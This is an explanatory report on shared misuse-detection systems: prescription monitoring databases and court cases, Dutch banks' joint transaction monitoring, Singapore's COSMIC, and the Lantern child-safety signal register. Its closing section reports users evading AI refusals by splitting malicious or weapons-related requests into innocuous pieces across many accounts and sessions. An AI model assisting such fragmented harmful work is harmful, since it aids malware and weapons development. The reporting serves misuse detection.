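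The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. It returned to phone records in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about the location history that Google stored for its users. It held that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment even when they obtain only a short period of location data. The ruling could help patients argue that a request for a few prescriptions is still a search. But the Court again distinguished location data from bank records, partly because phone users do not really want a company to see where they have been. Patients do want the pharmacist to read their prescriptions, so both sides could cite the ruling.

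### The argument for police access

A Nevada case shows why police value these records. In 2018, an informant told police that Myron Motley regularly traveled from California to Reno to obtain and sell prescription drugs. The state's database showed that one physician had prescribed him opioids equivalent to an average of 279 milligrams of morphine a day over several years. Federal guidance at the time was for doctors to avoid exceeding 90 milligrams a day or to justify it carefully. Other records showed that the same physician had prescribed large amounts to Motley's associates. Police used this information to obtain warrants for a tracking device and a wiretap, and a jury later convicted Motley of conspiracy and drug distribution.

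The database let the police check an informant's story quickly and connect several patients to one doctor. If they had needed probable cause to search it, they might sometimes have been unable to get the evidence to show probable cause. The First Circuit also stressed that Congress did not intend federal drug investigations to depend on each state's willingness to cooperate.

According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a California court allowed the state's medical board to obtain records from the prescription database, including five patients' full prescription histories, while investigating a physician. The court accepted that the patients had a reasonable expectation of privacy but found that the state's interest in protecting people from incompetent doctors and overprescribing justified the intrusion.

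The Ninth Circuit upheld the Nevada search in *United States v. Motley* (2023), reasoning that decades of close regulation had left patients with no reasonable expectation of privacy in opioid records. It expressed no view on other prescriptions. Judge Susan Graber agreed that the evidence was admissible but doubted that reasoning. She noted that Nevada let police search records of every controlled drug with a medical use, including records that could reveal treatment for delayed puberty, panic disorder or weight loss from AIDS. In its brief in *United States v. Motley* (2024), the ACLU also argued that the court's reasoning endangered the privacy of people taking many common medicines.

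Graber suggested that a narrower law would probably be constitutional if it covered only the most dangerous drugs and required pharmacies to warn patients about possible searches. She pointed out that the informant's detailed account, parts of which the police had confirmed, was enough to justify the tracking device without the prescription records. A warrant requirement would therefore probably not have stopped this investigation.

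### A search of 480 fire-service employees

A search in Utah had much less to justify it. In 2013, the Unified Fire Authority, which serves communities around Salt Lake City, found that morphine was missing from some of its ambulances. A local detective, James Woods, responded by searching the state's prescription database for the records of about 480 of the authority's employees. He had no warrant, and Utah law did not require one at the time.

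The database could not show who had taken the morphine, because it records only what pharmacies dispense. At best, it might identify employees who used a lot of opioids, most of whom would have had a medical reason. Woods came to suspect two men of misusing prescriptions. Prosecutors never charged either man with the thefts. They charged both with prescription drug offenses, but both cases were dismissed.

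The defense argued in a *Motion to Suppress* that the search was unreasonable under the federal and Utah constitutions. The defense noted that Utah's courts had recognized a right to privacy in information a customer gives to a bank, a right that federal law does not recognize. The two men later sued the detective, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that he was immune because no clearly established law had required a warrant when he made the search.

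Utah changed its law in 2015 to require police to get a warrant. As in Oregon, the requirement did not bind the federal government. The First Circuit cites a 2017 decision in which a federal court enforced a DEA subpoena for records from Utah's database. State legislators can therefore prevent a local detective from repeating the fire-service search, but they have less control over federal agents.

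### The Virginia ransom demand

On April 30, 2009, an intruder replaced the home page of Virginia's prescription monitoring program with a ransom note. The intruder demanded $10 million and claimed to have copied almost 8.3 million patient records and 35.5 million prescriptions, and to have then deleted the originals and the backup. State officials shut down the site and said they still had secure backups.

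The often-repeated figure of 8.3 million people exposed comes from the ransom note. It was slightly larger than Virginia's population, so the database probably contained duplicate entries or patients from other states. Virginia later sent warnings to about 530,000 people whose records might have included Social Security numbers, but the prescriptions of people whose records had no Social Security number could also have been exposed. It never became clear how many records the intruder copied.

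The New York system that the Supreme Court approved in 1977 used a computer with no outside connection, but Virginia's database had to be online so that doctors and pharmacists could reach it, including during appointments. Hackers can also steal records from separate pharmacies, but they would have to break into many of them to collect the same information.

### More drugs, more users and more sharing

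New York's original file received about 1.2 million prescriptions a year and covered only Schedule II, the most tightly controlled group of drugs with a medical use. Oregon has less than a quarter of New York's population, but its database also covers two less restricted groups and received about seven million prescriptions a year by 2014, according to the district court. The appeals court later gave the figure as 700,000, which may be a typo. Nevada covers Schedules II to V and requires pharmacies to report a code for the patient's diagnosis.

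Some states monitor drugs that federal law does not classify as controlled substances. London's *Predicting Drug Diversion* gives the example of gabapentin, a medicine for seizures and nerve pain. London adds that many programs also hold information such as drug arrests and convictions, child welfare cases, medical marijuana purchases, and naloxone supplies. A person who obtains naloxone to protect a relative could therefore leave a record in the same system police use to look for drug crime.

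The number of users has grown even more. In the 1970s, 41 state employees and investigators worked with New York's file, but now prescribers throughout the state must search its PDMP. London reports that insurance companies and marijuana dispensaries were also gaining access in some places, and that 38 programs sent prescribers reports comparing them with their colleagues. Forty-seven states allowed some sharing with other states, so a breach or improper search in one state can affect patients in another.

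London strongly opposes the programs and makes at least one mistake, confusing the company behind NarxCare with its former sister business, which the credit agency Equifax bought. But the figures on sharing and must-check laws come from a survey of the programs, and the state laws described in the court cases clearly show the trend.

The DEA has also requested bids to build a nationwide prescription database that could rank the top prescribers of drugs such as oxycodone and fentanyl, according to London. The request does not show that the system ever operated, but such a database would have gone well beyond a subpoena for one suspect's records. A doctor who treats dying patients would rank near the top for legitimate medical reasons. One of the Oregon plaintiffs, an internist whose patients were mostly elderly or in hospice care, had already faced a DEA investigation.

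Laws can limit growth. New Hampshire's law requires the program to delete records after three years and allows researchers to receive only information that does not identify patients. Such rules reduce what an intruder can steal and what police can obtain, but they give doctors a shorter history to consult.

### Whether monitoring keeps people from treatment

In *Whalen*, two parents testified that they feared the state's file would label their children as drug addicts, and one child had stopped taking a prescribed medicine as a result. One adult patient had begun getting drugs in another state. A doctor refused to prescribe any drug on the monitored list. The Supreme Court accepted that the file had discouraged some people from using medicines they needed, but noted that pharmacies were still filling about 100,000 of these prescriptions a month.

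That number shows that most access continued, but estimating how many patients stayed away would require knowing how many prescriptions there would have been without the file.

The Oregon plaintiffs gave similar accounts. The patients said that the possibility of a DEA search distressed them and might change how they sought treatment, while the doctor said that investigations had made him more reluctant to prescribe. In a 2019 brief, the ACLU of New Hampshire and the state's medical society also warned that warrantless searches could deter patients from getting care. These accounts make the problem believable, but they come from people and groups trying to win a lawsuit and do not show how common the problem is.

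There is better evidence that monitoring can reduce legitimate prescribing. In 1989, New York extended its three-part prescription forms to benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that includes Valium. Later studies found that benzodiazepine use fell by more than half among patients in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, while use in neighboring New Jersey changed little. Use also fell among patients with epilepsy, some of whom take these drugs to control seizures. The studies could not determine how much of the decline came from patients worried about privacy, doctors worried about investigators, or doctors who disliked the extra paperwork.

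Modern PDMPs raise the same difficulty, since the fall in opioid prescribing extended well beyond doctor shoppers. Oliva argues that doctors cut off patients partly because they fear the DEA, which can suspend their authority to prescribe controlled drugs or begin a criminal investigation. New medical guidelines and the effort of searching a database could also explain the fall. Even the drop in new-patient visits that Buchmueller and Carey found among Medicare patients is ambiguous, because billing records do not show whether someone stopped looking for extra pills or for a doctor who would treat their pain.

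The effect of police access is even harder to measure, because patients may not know who can see their records. A useful comparison would track prescriptions for anxiety, attention disorders and hormone treatment in states that changed their warrant rules but not the rest of their monitoring programs. If prescriptions fell where police gained easier access but not elsewhere, fear of searches would be a more likely explanation than paperwork or new guidelines.

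## Dutch banks' joint monitoring of transactions

Banks face a problem similar to doctor shopping. People who launder money, or hide that it comes from crime, often spread their accounts over several banks. Dutch bankers also use the word "shopping" for a criminal who is rejected by one bank and tries the next. In July 2020, five Dutch banks set up a company to search their combined records for payments that looked suspicious only when seen together. They decided to close it four years later.

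### Why each bank misses the chain

Suppose company A, which takes in cash from drug sales, pays company B for cleaning. B pays C for equipment, C pays D for advice, and D pays E, which buys a house. If each company uses a different bank, C's bank sees the payments from B and to D, but not where B got the money or what D did with it. No bank sees more than two of the four transfers, and those two look like a customer earning money and paying a bill. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, calls such a network of accounts a complex layering scheme.

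Real schemes can look just as ordinary. *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL* (O'Donoghue, 2024) describes one highlighted by the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives banks' reports. Employers in construction, parcel delivery and healthcare use criminals' cash to pay part of their staff's wages. They typically pay for the cash by bank transfer, using a false invoice to make the transfer look like a payment for work.

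Each bank's software looks for known patterns of laundering or for changes in a customer's behavior. Employees investigate the resulting alerts and report some of them. *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a brochure from the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), puts false alarms at 95 percent of several million alerts a year, which is a positive predictive value of 5 percent. Swift, the international payment messaging network, puts the industry-wide share of false alarms at about 70 to 95 percent.

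Under Dutch law, banks must report unusual payments, and the government decides which are suspicious, as the finance minister explained in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024). Dutch banks reported about 263,000 transactions in 2021, and the intelligence unit classed 47,000 of them as suspicious. NVB describes the rest as unnecessary reports, which is too harsh because a payment only has to be unusual for banks to report it.

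Seeing only part of a customer's finances also causes false alarms. In NVB's example, a market trader always deposits cash at one bank and receives card payments at another. When the first bank's deposit machine is out of order, the trader takes the cash to the second bank, whose software raises an alert because this customer has never deposited cash there. The first bank could have explained the deposit immediately.

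### Pseudonyms and alerts

ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank began studying joint monitoring in September 2019, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). They named their new company Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). The banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year (Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light*), but gave TMNL only their business customers' transactions.

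Before sending the data, each bank replaced account numbers, company names and other identifying details with strings of characters that meant nothing to TMNL. The same account had to get the same string every time so that TMNL could match a payment leaving one bank with its arrival at another. TMNL could then follow the money from A to E without knowing who the companies were.

TMNL searched for unusual patterns that crossed from one bank to another. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) describes a plan to use artificial intelligence and other new technologies for this. When TMNL found a pattern, it sent an alert to the bank concerned, which could match the string to one of its customers. The bank then investigated and decided whether to report the customer. The bank could not see other banks' transactions, which protected their customers but may have made some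 alerts hard to assess.

This division of work also had a legal purpose, because Dutch law did not let banks outsource their monitoring. Responding to a consultation by the Dutch central bank, TMNL argued that a company was not doing outsourced monitoring if it only supplied the technology and generated alerts, and the banks approved the methods and made the decisions.

*Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, a 2024 paper by TMNL's chief executive, Siegers, presents TMNL as a successful collaboration. But banks can set up such a system together without catching many launderers. NVB's brochure gives detailed figures for the banks' own alerts but none for TMNL's, so it doesn't show how many schemes TMNL found or how many of its alerts were correct.

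### The data protection authority's objections

On October 21, 2022, the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that would have given joint monitoring a clear legal basis and extended it to private individuals. Banks could have pooled all their customers' transactions except payments under €100 between individuals. A separate part of the bill addressed customers who shop around for a bank. If a customer showed signs of higher risk, the bank would have had to find out whether another bank had served or refused them, and that bank would have had to share what it knew about the risks.

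The Dutch Data Protection Authority had criticized an earlier draft in March 2020, before the banks founded TMNL. The government then added the €100 limit, required pseudonyms and restricted pooling to the five banks for the time being. In *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023), a letter to the finance minister, the authority explained why these changes were not enough. The five banks had 90 percent of the market, and pooling their data would cover about ten billion transactions a year by 35 million customers, few of whom had done anything suspicious. Payments can also reveal a person's health, religion and political views.

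The authority accepted that pseudonyms greatly reduce the danger if someone steals the data. But they do not protect a customer from the consequences of the analysis, because an alert is useful only if the bank can connect it to a real person. The authority also doubted that a national system suited a crime that often crosses borders. In the example above, the banks could no longer follow the money once one of the companies used a foreign bank.

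Its other main concern was that a refusal by one bank would count heavily against the customer at the next, so a person could lose access to every bank, "rightly or wrongly". In a paper for a parliamentary meeting in January 2023, the authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) added that the bill gave such people no remedy except a slow and expensive court case. The bill did require each bank to make its own assessment and banned automatic decisions. Bamboo Health gives doctors similar advice about its scores. A bank that fears a fine for accepting a money launderer has much the same reason for caution as a doctor who fears an investigation.

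NVB replied that honest customers would face fewer questions because banks could investigate more selectively. The €100 limit would already remove 60 to 70 percent of the transactions, and NVB defended setting it this low by saying that TMNL needed to know what was normal for a customer. The market trader shows why this could be true, but the bill left each bank responsible for its own monitoring, so the second bank's software might have raised the same alert anyway.

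The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The banks argued that they needed more data because their existing monitoring worked poorly. The authority argued that the system should not be expanded when nobody had shown how well it worked. In March 2026, the national audit office found that it was still unclear whether the banks' costly checks were effective, according to Dutch News' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026).

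### How the bill and the company ended

The bill stalled before parliament could vote on it. The Dutch government fell in July 2023, and on September 6 the lower house put the bill aside for the next government. TMNL was still expanding, and in November it invited other banks to join (AML Intelligence, 2023).

Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating a regulation on money laundering that would apply in every member state. The national governments had agreed that each country could decide whether to allow pooling. The European Parliament wanted one rule for everyone, and the European Commission feared that financial companies would move to whichever country had the loosest rules. The Netherlands was the only government that insisted on keeping the national choice, and it lost. The finance ministry compared the outcome with its own bill in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke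 transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*:

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pool data | Banks in the Netherlands | Banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, across the EU |
| Whose data | All customers, except payments under €100 between individuals | Customers linked to higher risk, and those who need further checks to settle whether they are |
| Reports already made to the authorities | Not included | Included if the financial intelligence unit agrees |
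| Approval | No formal check beforehand | Regulators check the safeguards before pooling begins |

The EU rules are wider than the Dutch bill in some ways, since they would let investigators follow money across borders. But they do not allow a company to collect everyone's transactions and then look for suspicious ones. On February 25, 2024, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that TMNL did not comply with the EU rules (Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*).

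On April 16, the finance minister told parliament that none of the bill's measures could stay in their existing form once the regulation applied. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2024) proposed keeping only a limit on cash payments. The same day, the minister confirmed that TMNL could continue if it met the new conditions. An amendment of June 26 removed information sharing from the bill, and in early July the banks announced that they would wind TMNL down. On September 24, the lower house passed what remained of the bill, a ban on cash payments of €3,000 or more for goods.

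The banks said they were winding down TMNL because its model was incompatible with the regulation, and they planned to explore one that would comply, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). But the regulation does not apply until July 2027, and the financial intelligence unit called the decision premature. The loss of the Dutch bill probably mattered too, because it left TMNL with no prospect of including individuals and no firmer legal basis in the meantime.

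The banks still want to share data. In its later *Position Paper NextGen Poortwachters*, NVB welcomes the regulation as an opportunity and proposes dropping checks that do little to disrupt criminals. The data protection authority has raised concerns about the law that will implement the new European rules, and wants proof that the measures work (Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*).

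### Project Aurora's simulated launderers

In Project Aurora, reported in 2023, BIS tested what pooling might achieve. Its researchers created artificial records of payments by people and companies, and planted money-laundering schemes among them. They compared how many schemes various methods could find using records from one bank, a whole country or several countries.

The best methods found up to three times as many complex schemes as the usual approach, with up to 80 percent fewer false positives. In the usual approach, each bank applies fixed rules to its own data. Part of the gain came from replacing those rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing anything.

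Aurora also tested ways to analyze data jointly without sharing the raw records. In federated learning, each bank trains a model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned, which a coordinator combines into a common model. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, and differential privacy adds random noise to hide individual details. These methods answer part of the Dutch authority's objection, since no company would hold a readable copy of everyone's payments, but they would still subject every customer to the analysis.

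In the Netherlands, 950 of every 1,000 alerts are false. With the best results, false alerts would fall by 80 percent, to 190, and correct ones would triple, from 50 to 150. About 44 percent of alerts would then be correct, up from 5 percent, but most would still concern innocent customers.

Real banks are unlikely to do as well. The researchers knew which payments belonged to a scheme, whereas a real bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. A model can also learn patterns peculiar to the program that generated the data, and simulated launderers don't change their methods after being caught. The researchers also chose how common laundering was in the data.

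*Project Hertha*, a later BIS experiment with the Bank of England, suggests a smaller benefit. It looked for criminal patterns in data from a simulated payment system, which covered transfers between all the banks but included few details about each transfer. Adding this analysis to the banks' own monitoring helped them find 12 percent more illicit accounts. This result is not directly comparable with Aurora's, because Aurora measured detection of whole schemes rather than accounts and used a weaker baseline.

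### Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore's banks share much less information. In April 2024, the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, opened the COSMIC platform with six large banks. It covers three risks in commercial banking: shell companies, fraudulent trade finance, and payments that help countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. The banks do not share their ordinary transaction records, and any sharing was voluntary in the first phase.

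A bank may share a customer's details only after the customer shows enough warning signs from a set list, and the rules become stricter as the consequences grow. Suppose a new trading company receives large sums that don't fit its stated business. If it shows enough warning signs, its bank can ask another bank that deals with the company for information. If the signs are more serious, the bank can send a warning without being asked. If the bank reports the company to the authorities and decides to close its account, it can also put the company on a watchlist that the other banks can see.

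A bank that receives such information must make its own assessment and should not drop a customer because of COSMIC alone. This addresses the Dutch authority's fear of exclusion, but it relies on banks being willing to keep a customer whom a competitor has just rejected. There is little public evidence yet of how often the exchanges have exposed a launderer or led a bank to close an honest company's account.

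### Pooling everyone's records or sharing after suspicion

COSMIC resembles the part of the Dutch bill that would have made banks ask each other about risky customers. Both are well suited to detecting someone who tries another bank after one has already caught them. They are less useful against a chain like the one from A to E, where each company behaves normally at its own bank and gives no bank a reason to ask about it.

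The EU regulation falls between COSMIC and TMNL, because it allows continuous joint analysis but only of selected customers. How much the analysis can reveal depends on which customers the banks select. If C is the only company in the chain whose bank considers it risky, the pool will contain the payments from B to C and from C to D, both of which C's bank could already see. If B and D are both in the pool, it will contain all four payments.

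Sharing after suspicion can work better if gatekeepers need less suspicion to ask each other about a person than to act against them. In the earlier example, a person wants to make twelve requests across six gatekeepers, each of which investigates anyone who makes five. If the gatekeepers share information only about people they are already investigating, the person can make two requests to each without any information being shared. If each gatekeeper may instead ask the others after a second request, the person can make only one request to each, six in all, before a gatekeeper may ask about them.

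The drawback is that gatekeepers would exchange information about everyone who makes a second request, and most of these people would have an innocent reason. Gatekeepers would not exchange information about people who make only one request, whereas a PDMP records every patient who fills even one prescription for a monitored drug.

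## Lantern: sharing signals about accounts between online platforms

An adult looking for children to exploit may pose as a teenager in an online game, befriend a child and then suggest a private chat on another app. The game company sees a friendly conversation, and the app's company doesn't see how the two met. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* cites a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which two-thirds of minors said that someone they met online had asked them to move from a public forum to a private conversation on a different platform.

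The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched Lantern in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. Lantern is a shared register through which companies can warn each other about people who sexually exploit children. In *Announcing Lantern*, the coalition's head, Sean Litton, describes two main dangers. One is grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them sexually. The other is financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a young person's intimate images unless they pay.

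Like Singapore's banks, the companies share information only after one of them has found something wrong. Lantern therefore can't catch an offender whose behavior looks innocent on every service.

### How a signal travels

In one early case, the chat service Discord removed a user who appeared to be grooming minors. It reported the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, and shared information about the user through Lantern. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then searched its services and removed several accounts that the same person ran. Meta also found signs that the user was in a sexual relationship with a minor and reported this to NCMEC.

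A company that finds a violation first deals with it on its own service and reports anything illegal. It can then upload a signal to ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built and hosts for free. Before uploading, staff must review the case and attach at least one tag, such as "grooming" or "sextortion", from a shared list. The company can choose to share the signal only with selected companies. Other companies choose which signals to run against their own services, review any matches, and can report back on whether the signal was useful.

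Signals that identify content include web addresses, file fingerprints, code words that offenders use, and prompts for AI image generators. Signals that identify accounts are usually usernames or email addresses. Companies may not share passport numbers, details of a person's job or education, or sensitive personal characteristics, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023).

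A signal is a lead for a company to investigate. If a game company receives the email address of someone whom a chat service banned for grooming, it should review what that person did in the game and act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. Lantern has no function for closing accounts automatically. Requiring each company to do its own review protects people whom the first company accused wrongly, but it can also leave a real offender in the game until there is evidence of abuse there.

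### Who may join

Joining Lantern is free, but a company must have published rules against child exploitation, a privacy policy that covers sharing information for safety, staff who can investigate by hand, and a way for users to appeal. It must also sign a legal agreement with the other companies and go through training and a compliance check every year. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 failed the check and had to leave, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

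Governments, police, charities and researchers cannot join Lantern. The companies also promise not to accept signals from governments, which makes it harder for a state to use Lantern against people it dislikes. But the limits on membership mean that nobody outside the industry can routinely check the signals.

Three financial companies take part in Lantern: PayPal, Western Union and Block, which runs Cash App. They can receive signals but not send them, and they use a separate database. During the pilot for these companies, technology companies could share a case with them only after confirming that it involved money, for example through a payment. Block used signals from Meta to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material.

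### What the companies report

The latest annual figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, published in April 2026. The first column below includes the pilot.

| | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at year end | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Signals shared | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals that were account information | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
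| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

These actions are in addition to any that the company that uploaded the signal had already taken. The count is probably too low, because companies report actions voluntarily and some have only just begun to use Lantern.

The number of signals more than tripled in 2025, but the number that identified accounts fell by 87 percent. Account information now makes up less than 1 percent of what companies share, compared with 20 percent up to 2023. More than half of the account signals in 2025 concerned people distributing abuse material, and about a third concerned grooming.

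The number of accounts acted on also fell 69 percent, even though 26 companies reported results, up from ten the year before. The drop in account signals may be part of the reason, but the figures do not show which kinds of signal led to action, and a web address can lead to accounts too. During the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA gave Meta the addresses of pages containing abuse material. Meta investigated and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts, equal to about a third of all the accounts in the first column. One large investigation can therefore change a year's total substantially.

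The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline in account signals. It is encouraging companies to share several details about each offender, which makes a match more likely, and to focus on recent events.

### Wrong signals and prevented harm

None of these figures shows how many signals were wrong. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information, but they delete expired signals as well as those that should not have been there. The coalition keeps only the deletion date and the type of signal, so it cannot tell how many were mistakes. Dividing actions by signals does not give a success rate either, because companies acted on more than four accounts for every account signal they shared in 2025.

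A small trial in 2024 comes closest to measuring Lantern's positive predictive value. One company had noticed offenders who kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people to contact them elsewhere under particular usernames. It passed the usernames to a second company, which investigated and took action on 73.5 percent of them. Some of the other usernames may have belonged to different people, or to offenders who had done nothing detectable on the second service. The trial probably shows Lantern at its best, because the offenders themselves had advertised the usernames.

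Acting on an account can mean anything from a warning to a permanent ban, and one person may have many accounts. The totals also do not show how many users appealed successfully.

It is even harder to tell how much abuse Lantern has prevented. In the most persuasive case, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be coercing boys into producing sexual images. He seemed to be the head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Police later arrested him, and he lost the position. Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC, so the police might have found him anyway, but Meta's investigation gave them more information.

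The cases the coalition chose to publish do not show what usually happens after a company closes an account. Some offenders may give up, while others may open a new account or move to a service outside Lantern, much as some patients who lost their prescriptions turned to dealers. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that some signals have stopped working because offenders have learned to avoid them.

### AI companies in Lantern

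OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the 35 companies that now take part in Lantern, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a two-day event that OpenAI hosted that year, where engineers from nine companies worked on connecting to Lantern or improving it. Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop AI models and take part, but the published cases involve services such as Instagram and Xbox.

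Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses shared by social media companies, most commonly links to services that use AI to undress people in photographs. These signals can help a platform block a link, but they do not identify anyone who misused a chatbot or image generator.

Prompts could be more useful to AI companies, because if one company finds a prompt that someone used to make abuse images, another could search for it on its own service. The published figures combine prompts with keywords, so they don't show how often this happens. The Tech Coalition planned to recruit more AI companies in 2026 and set up a group where they could work out what to share. It has not published figures on what OpenAI has contributed or found.

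### BSR's human rights assessment

The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on social responsibility, to assess Lantern before its launch. BSR concluded that Lantern could fill an important gap in child protection but could also make one company's mistake much worse. A company that receives a username does not see the conversation that led to the accusation. If several companies trust the signal, an innocent person could lose several accounts and have to appeal to each company separately.

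Lantern's main protection is that every company must do its own review. BSR found that most did, but that others might act on signals automatically because they had too few staff or a different approach to moderation. Laws that punish companies for leaving abuse material online could also pressure them to skip this review.

Some people are more likely than others to be falsely accused. BSR gives the example of gay and transgender people, because some people wrongly describe their discussions of sexuality as grooming. Sex workers are also at risk because they post more sexual material, as are people of color because detection software can misjudge their age. BSR assessed the risks before the full program started, so it could not say how often false accusations would happen.

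Its 19 recommendations included having experts review the most sensitive signals, limiting bulk downloads, and, once Lantern was more established, investigating outside audits and access for trusted researchers. In its published response, the Tech Coalition said it had carried out nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Researchers still cannot join Lantern, but the coalition has since made training compulsory and told its staff to reject government requests for data whenever possible. Three companies received requests for information related to Lantern in 2024, but the coalition did not publish the outcomes.

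Lantern has also relaxed one of its original limits. In 2023 the only information companies could share about children or teenagers was fingerprints of abuse material. BSR advised keeping that rule unless evidence showed that other information was necessary. By 2025 the coalition had introduced a procedure for sharing information when a minor is the main offender, with extra checks and fewer recipients. There was a real need for this, since Meta had found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. But the change also shows that a register's limits can loosen once it is running.

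Other privacy objections concern scanning, which Lantern does not require. MIT CAMS's *Stopping Online Child Porn Is a Worthy Goal* (2025) criticizes proposed laws that would make companies search private messages. It warns that errors could expose innocent people to police investigation and that governments could use the same access to find their critics. Lantern involves far fewer people, since a company must find a violation before it shares anything. But each signal can prompt other companies to search their own services, and the signal's accuracy depends on how the first company found the violation.

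### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco named Mark noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked him to send photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google's online storage, where Google's software flagged them as possible abuse. Two days later Google disabled his account. It also reported him to NCMEC. Kashmir Hill described the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022.

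Mark lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The San Francisco police searched his Google data under a warrant. The investigator decided that there had been no crime but could not reach Mark, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark later sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had also been concerned by a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

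Google's scanning made the mistake more than two years before Lantern launched, and no other company had sent a signal about Mark. But an employee had reviewed the photographs, and Lantern relies on the same check before a company shares a signal. If Google had shared Mark's email address, other companies would have received the accusation without the messages to the doctor. Companies that followed the rules would have searched their own services, found nothing and left him alone. Any that did not could have closed more of his accounts, and the police report might not have persuaded them to reopen those accounts.

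### File fingerprints and account signals

A shared list of known abuse images would not have flagged Mark's photographs, because they were new. Such lists contain fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. MD5, one common type, matches only exact copies, while others, such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, can recognize an image after someone has resized or slightly edited it. A platform compares the fingerprint of each new upload with the list, so it can find a known image without keeping a copy of the original.

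NCMEC and several other organizations already shared lists of these fingerprints before Lantern. Fingerprints made up 38 percent of Lantern's signals in 2025. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that AI developers generally cannot legally possess abuse material, but can get fingerprints from organizations such as NCMEC and use them to find known images in their training data.

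An account signal identifies a person rather than a file, so a mistaken signal has different effects from a mistaken fingerprint. If a company wrongly adds the fingerprint of a family's medical photograph to a list, the error affects people who upload that photograph. If it wrongly shares the father's email address, other services can come to suspect him even if he has never uploaded a picture to them. Reviewers can also check a fingerprint match by looking at the file, whereas checking an account signal may mean searching through a person's messages.

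Someone still has to judge what belongs on the list of fingerprints. In 2024, most of the PDQ fingerprints in Lantern were for material that sexualized minors, a category that includes images that may be legal. A match can also lead to a closed account or a report to the police, so a mistake can be serious even though the fingerprint contains no name.

The main weakness of fingerprints is that they miss anything new. An image generator can produce new abuse images. According to Kale and colleagues, NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child exploitation in the first half of 2025. Grooming may involve no image until the child sends one. By sharing a signal about the account, one company can warn the next before that happens.

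## How actors spread work across AI services, and how well it is detected

AI companies have found people splitting requests in four main ways. Some open many accounts at one provider. Others use different providers for different parts of a job, or move to another account or model after a refusal or a ban. Many buy access from resellers, who mix the requests of unrelated customers. A single operation may do all of these things. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own reports on misuse they have stopped, so it is a much better guide to what people have tried than to how often they try it.

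### Many accounts at one provider

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, so the developer asked for pieces of code that could also have innocent uses and probably put them together elsewhere. A group of Korean-speaking users used each account for one task, such as converting a browser extension, and many of the accounts were active during the same short periods.

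OpenAI says a meaningful share of the misuse it finds falls in a "gray zone" like this, where a request to translate text or fix code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Investigators may have to find that context outside the conversation. In another case, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information.

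Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian malware developer who used free Claude accounts under 16 separate organizations. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. A group in Yemen split up its work on missile guidance software in the same way, so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

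Accounts linked to a harmful project can contain harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of armed drones, and eight contained only ordinary freelance work.

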